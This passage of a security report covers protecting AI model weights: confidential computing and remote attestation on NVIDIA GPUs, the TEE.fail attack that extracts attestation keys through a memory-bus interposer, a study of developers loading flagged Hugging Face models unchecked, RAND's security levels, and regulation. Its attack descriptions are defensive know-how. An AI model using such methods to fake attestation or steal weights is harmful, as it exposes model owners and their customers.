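Stolen credentials often give an attacker access to the machine where a model runs. Encryption can protect the weights on a disk or in transit, but a server normally has to decrypt them to use them, and anyone with root access can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

In confidential computing, the customer's program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the host's software cannot obtain. NVIDIA added support for this to its H100 GPU. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other, and the GPU blocks the host from reading the protected part of its memory.

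The customer also needs evidence that the provider has really turned the protection on. A process called remote attestation provides it.

1. The customer's software sends the machine a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
2. The processor and the GPU each produce a report on the firmware and settings in use. The processor's report also covers the software that started in the virtual machine. Each chip signs its report, including the random number, with a secret key.
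3. The customer uses the manufacturers' certificates to check the signatures, then compares the reports with a list of expected values.
4. If everything matches, the customer sends the key that decrypts the weights.

A confidential virtual machine would protect the contract company if another customer exploited a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit and became root on the host. The company's program would need a virtual machine to itself, because containers in the same one can still attack each other.

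Confidential computing would do little against the attacks on Triton, vLLM and LiteLLM, because the attacker's code ran inside the program that the encryption protects, which has to read its data unencrypted. Attestation might reveal a tampered version of LiteLLM if the customer had recorded the hash of a good one. But it would accept a vulnerable version of Triton as long as that was the version the customer expected.

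Confidential computing also can't help owners of the RTX A6000, the card on which the Rowhammer researchers had the most success, because the card doesn't support it. They have to rely on error correction (ECC) and the IOMMU.

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that confidential computing slowed most language-model requests by less than 7%, and larger models with long texts almost not at all. Nearly all of the slowdown came from encrypting data moving between the CPU and the GPU, so a program that moves data back and forth more often would slow down more. The operator also has to update the list of expected values with every new version, or attestation will reject legitimate software.

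### TEE.fail and the person who can open the server

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack which showed that confidential computing protects much less well against someone with physical access to the machine. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area where the customer's program runs.

Researchers put a small circuit board between a server and one of its DDR5 memory modules to record the data passing between them. The equipment cost less than $1,000. The data was encrypted, but Intel and AMD use encryption that always produces the same output for the same data at the same address. The researchers could see when a value repeated, and they could reconstruct a secret key by watching the traffic while the processor used it.

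Some of the keys they recovered were the ones Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one, and the customer will send that computer the key to the weights. The team showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's GPU protection, which relies on a trustworthy virtual machine on the CPU side, so they did not need to break the GPU's own encryption.

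TEE.fail requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system, so nobody could have used it over the internet against the victims in the earlier cases. Intel and AMD also say they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind.

An attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key and offer the machine as a protected place to run other people's models. A customer who accepts any computer with a valid attestation is therefore in more danger than one who rents from a known data centre with locked rooms and staff records. Confidential computing is still worth having against other tenants and remote intruders, but customers must still trust whoever has physical access to the server.

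### How developers use flagged models

Many developers skip even the simple defences when they load a model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names and also looked for the models in hosted apps and derived models.

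| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---:|
| Flagged models named in GitHub code | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| Places in the code that name one | 21,313 |
| GitHub repositories containing those places | 5,040 |
| Software packages from such repositories | 185 |
| Models trained further from a flagged model | 419 |
| Hosted apps on Hugging Face that name one | 1,239 |

The team then studied how the code used these names. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, left out test files, and converted each one into a graph of how data moves through the program. An algorithm searched the graphs for recurring patterns around a flagged model's name. None of these patterns included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin. Where the code tested a condition before loading a model, the test usually determined which model to use or whether a copy was already on the disk.

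For the most common frameworks, Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the program loaded the model in a way that could trigger the reported flaw. They found 553 such cases, and in 533 of them the danger was code that runs when the file loads. Of these 533, 272 used functions that the team classed as having no safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had disabled a safeguard or not enabled it.

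The count of 261 may overstate the danger. Current versions of PyTorch restrict pickle loading by default, so a developer who doesn't mention the safeguard may still get it. The researchers did not run any of the programs or check which versions their users had installed.

The figure of 21,000 also needs care, because a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The flagged models include Ultralytics' own YOLO11 and a model that Hugging Face uses for testing, whose name appeared most often (976 times in 350 repositories). On the other hand, the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running. The lack of checks is the more solid finding, and it is consistent with the continued popularity of pickle files on Hugging Face.

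SafeTensors would not fix every case. The team found 48 places where the developer had explicitly allowed a model's repository to run its own Python code, which is dangerous whatever format the weights use. Old formats also spread to new models. Of the 24 models derived from one popular flagged model, only four have moved to SafeTensors.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest warning developers when they download a flagged model, not only on its web page. This looks practical because many AI libraries use the same few Hugging Face download functions, so a warning there would reach most of their users.

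The same researchers had earlier studied what developers report. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), released in December 2025, they collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects. Searching for words such as "vulnerability" found only about 1% of them. They trained a language model to recognise security discussions that lack such words, and it identified 312,868, or 14% of the total.

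They read a sample of 753 and sorted them into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. Incompatible dependencies and unsafe file loading were among the most frequent problems. Software problems often had a concrete fix, such as updating a vulnerable package, but problems with models and data often did not. For example, a model that reveals private data may have no corrected version.

The 14% is a rough estimate. The team tested its classifier on only 100 discussions, of which 18 were about security, so a few mistakes would change its measured accuracy a lot. The definition of security was broad and included accidental failures. Attacks that no developer noticed would also be missing from the discussions.

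### RAND's levels for protecting weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) is a report from the research organisation RAND on how much protection a valuable model needs. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
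| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and dishonest employees |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, limiting who and what can read them, and using confidential computing. It expected SL5 to take at least five more years of work and to require help from national security agencies.

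AI companies have since adopted parts of this approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, including requiring two people to approve sensitive access and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic said it did not expect these measures to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

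A limit on outgoing data helps protect model weights because they are so large. The 405-billion-weight model in vLLM's example takes up 810 GB. At one megabyte per second, copying it out would take more than nine days, which gives the owner time to notice. The limit does not protect passwords and keys because they are tiny; the 136 keys that the agents read at Hugging Face would have fitted in a short email.

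RAND's levels, which cover the theft of weights from the company that owns them, also have little relevance to most of the victims in these cases. LiteLLM had no valuable weights to lose, but its compromise put the secrets of thousands of other organisations at risk.

### Laws and official guidance

The laws that most clearly require protecting weights apply only to the largest AI developers. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Companies that choose to follow the accompanying code of practice are expected to state which attackers, including insiders, they intend to withstand.

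California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own plan for protecting unreleased weights from theft and alteration, but it does not prescribe particular controls such as SL3 or signed releases.

Smaller companies, such as the contract company, mostly have voluntary guidance. Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, two of which cover infrastructure and the supply chain. In May 2025, CISA, the US National Security Agency and several allied governments published *AI Data Security*, which recommends digital signatures and records of where data came from.

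The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies more directly to the software in these cases, because it covers most commercial products with digital components, whether or not they involve AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident. An incident counts as severe if it can put malicious code into a product. The Act's wider duties, including secure design and security updates, begin in December 2027.

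Open-source projects that nobody sells are largely exempt, but LiteLLM has a paid edition, so the reporting duty probably applied to its October release. A report within 24 hours can help authorities warn people to replace their keys, but it would have come too late to stop anyone installing version 1.107.0, which PyPI removed in less than two hours.
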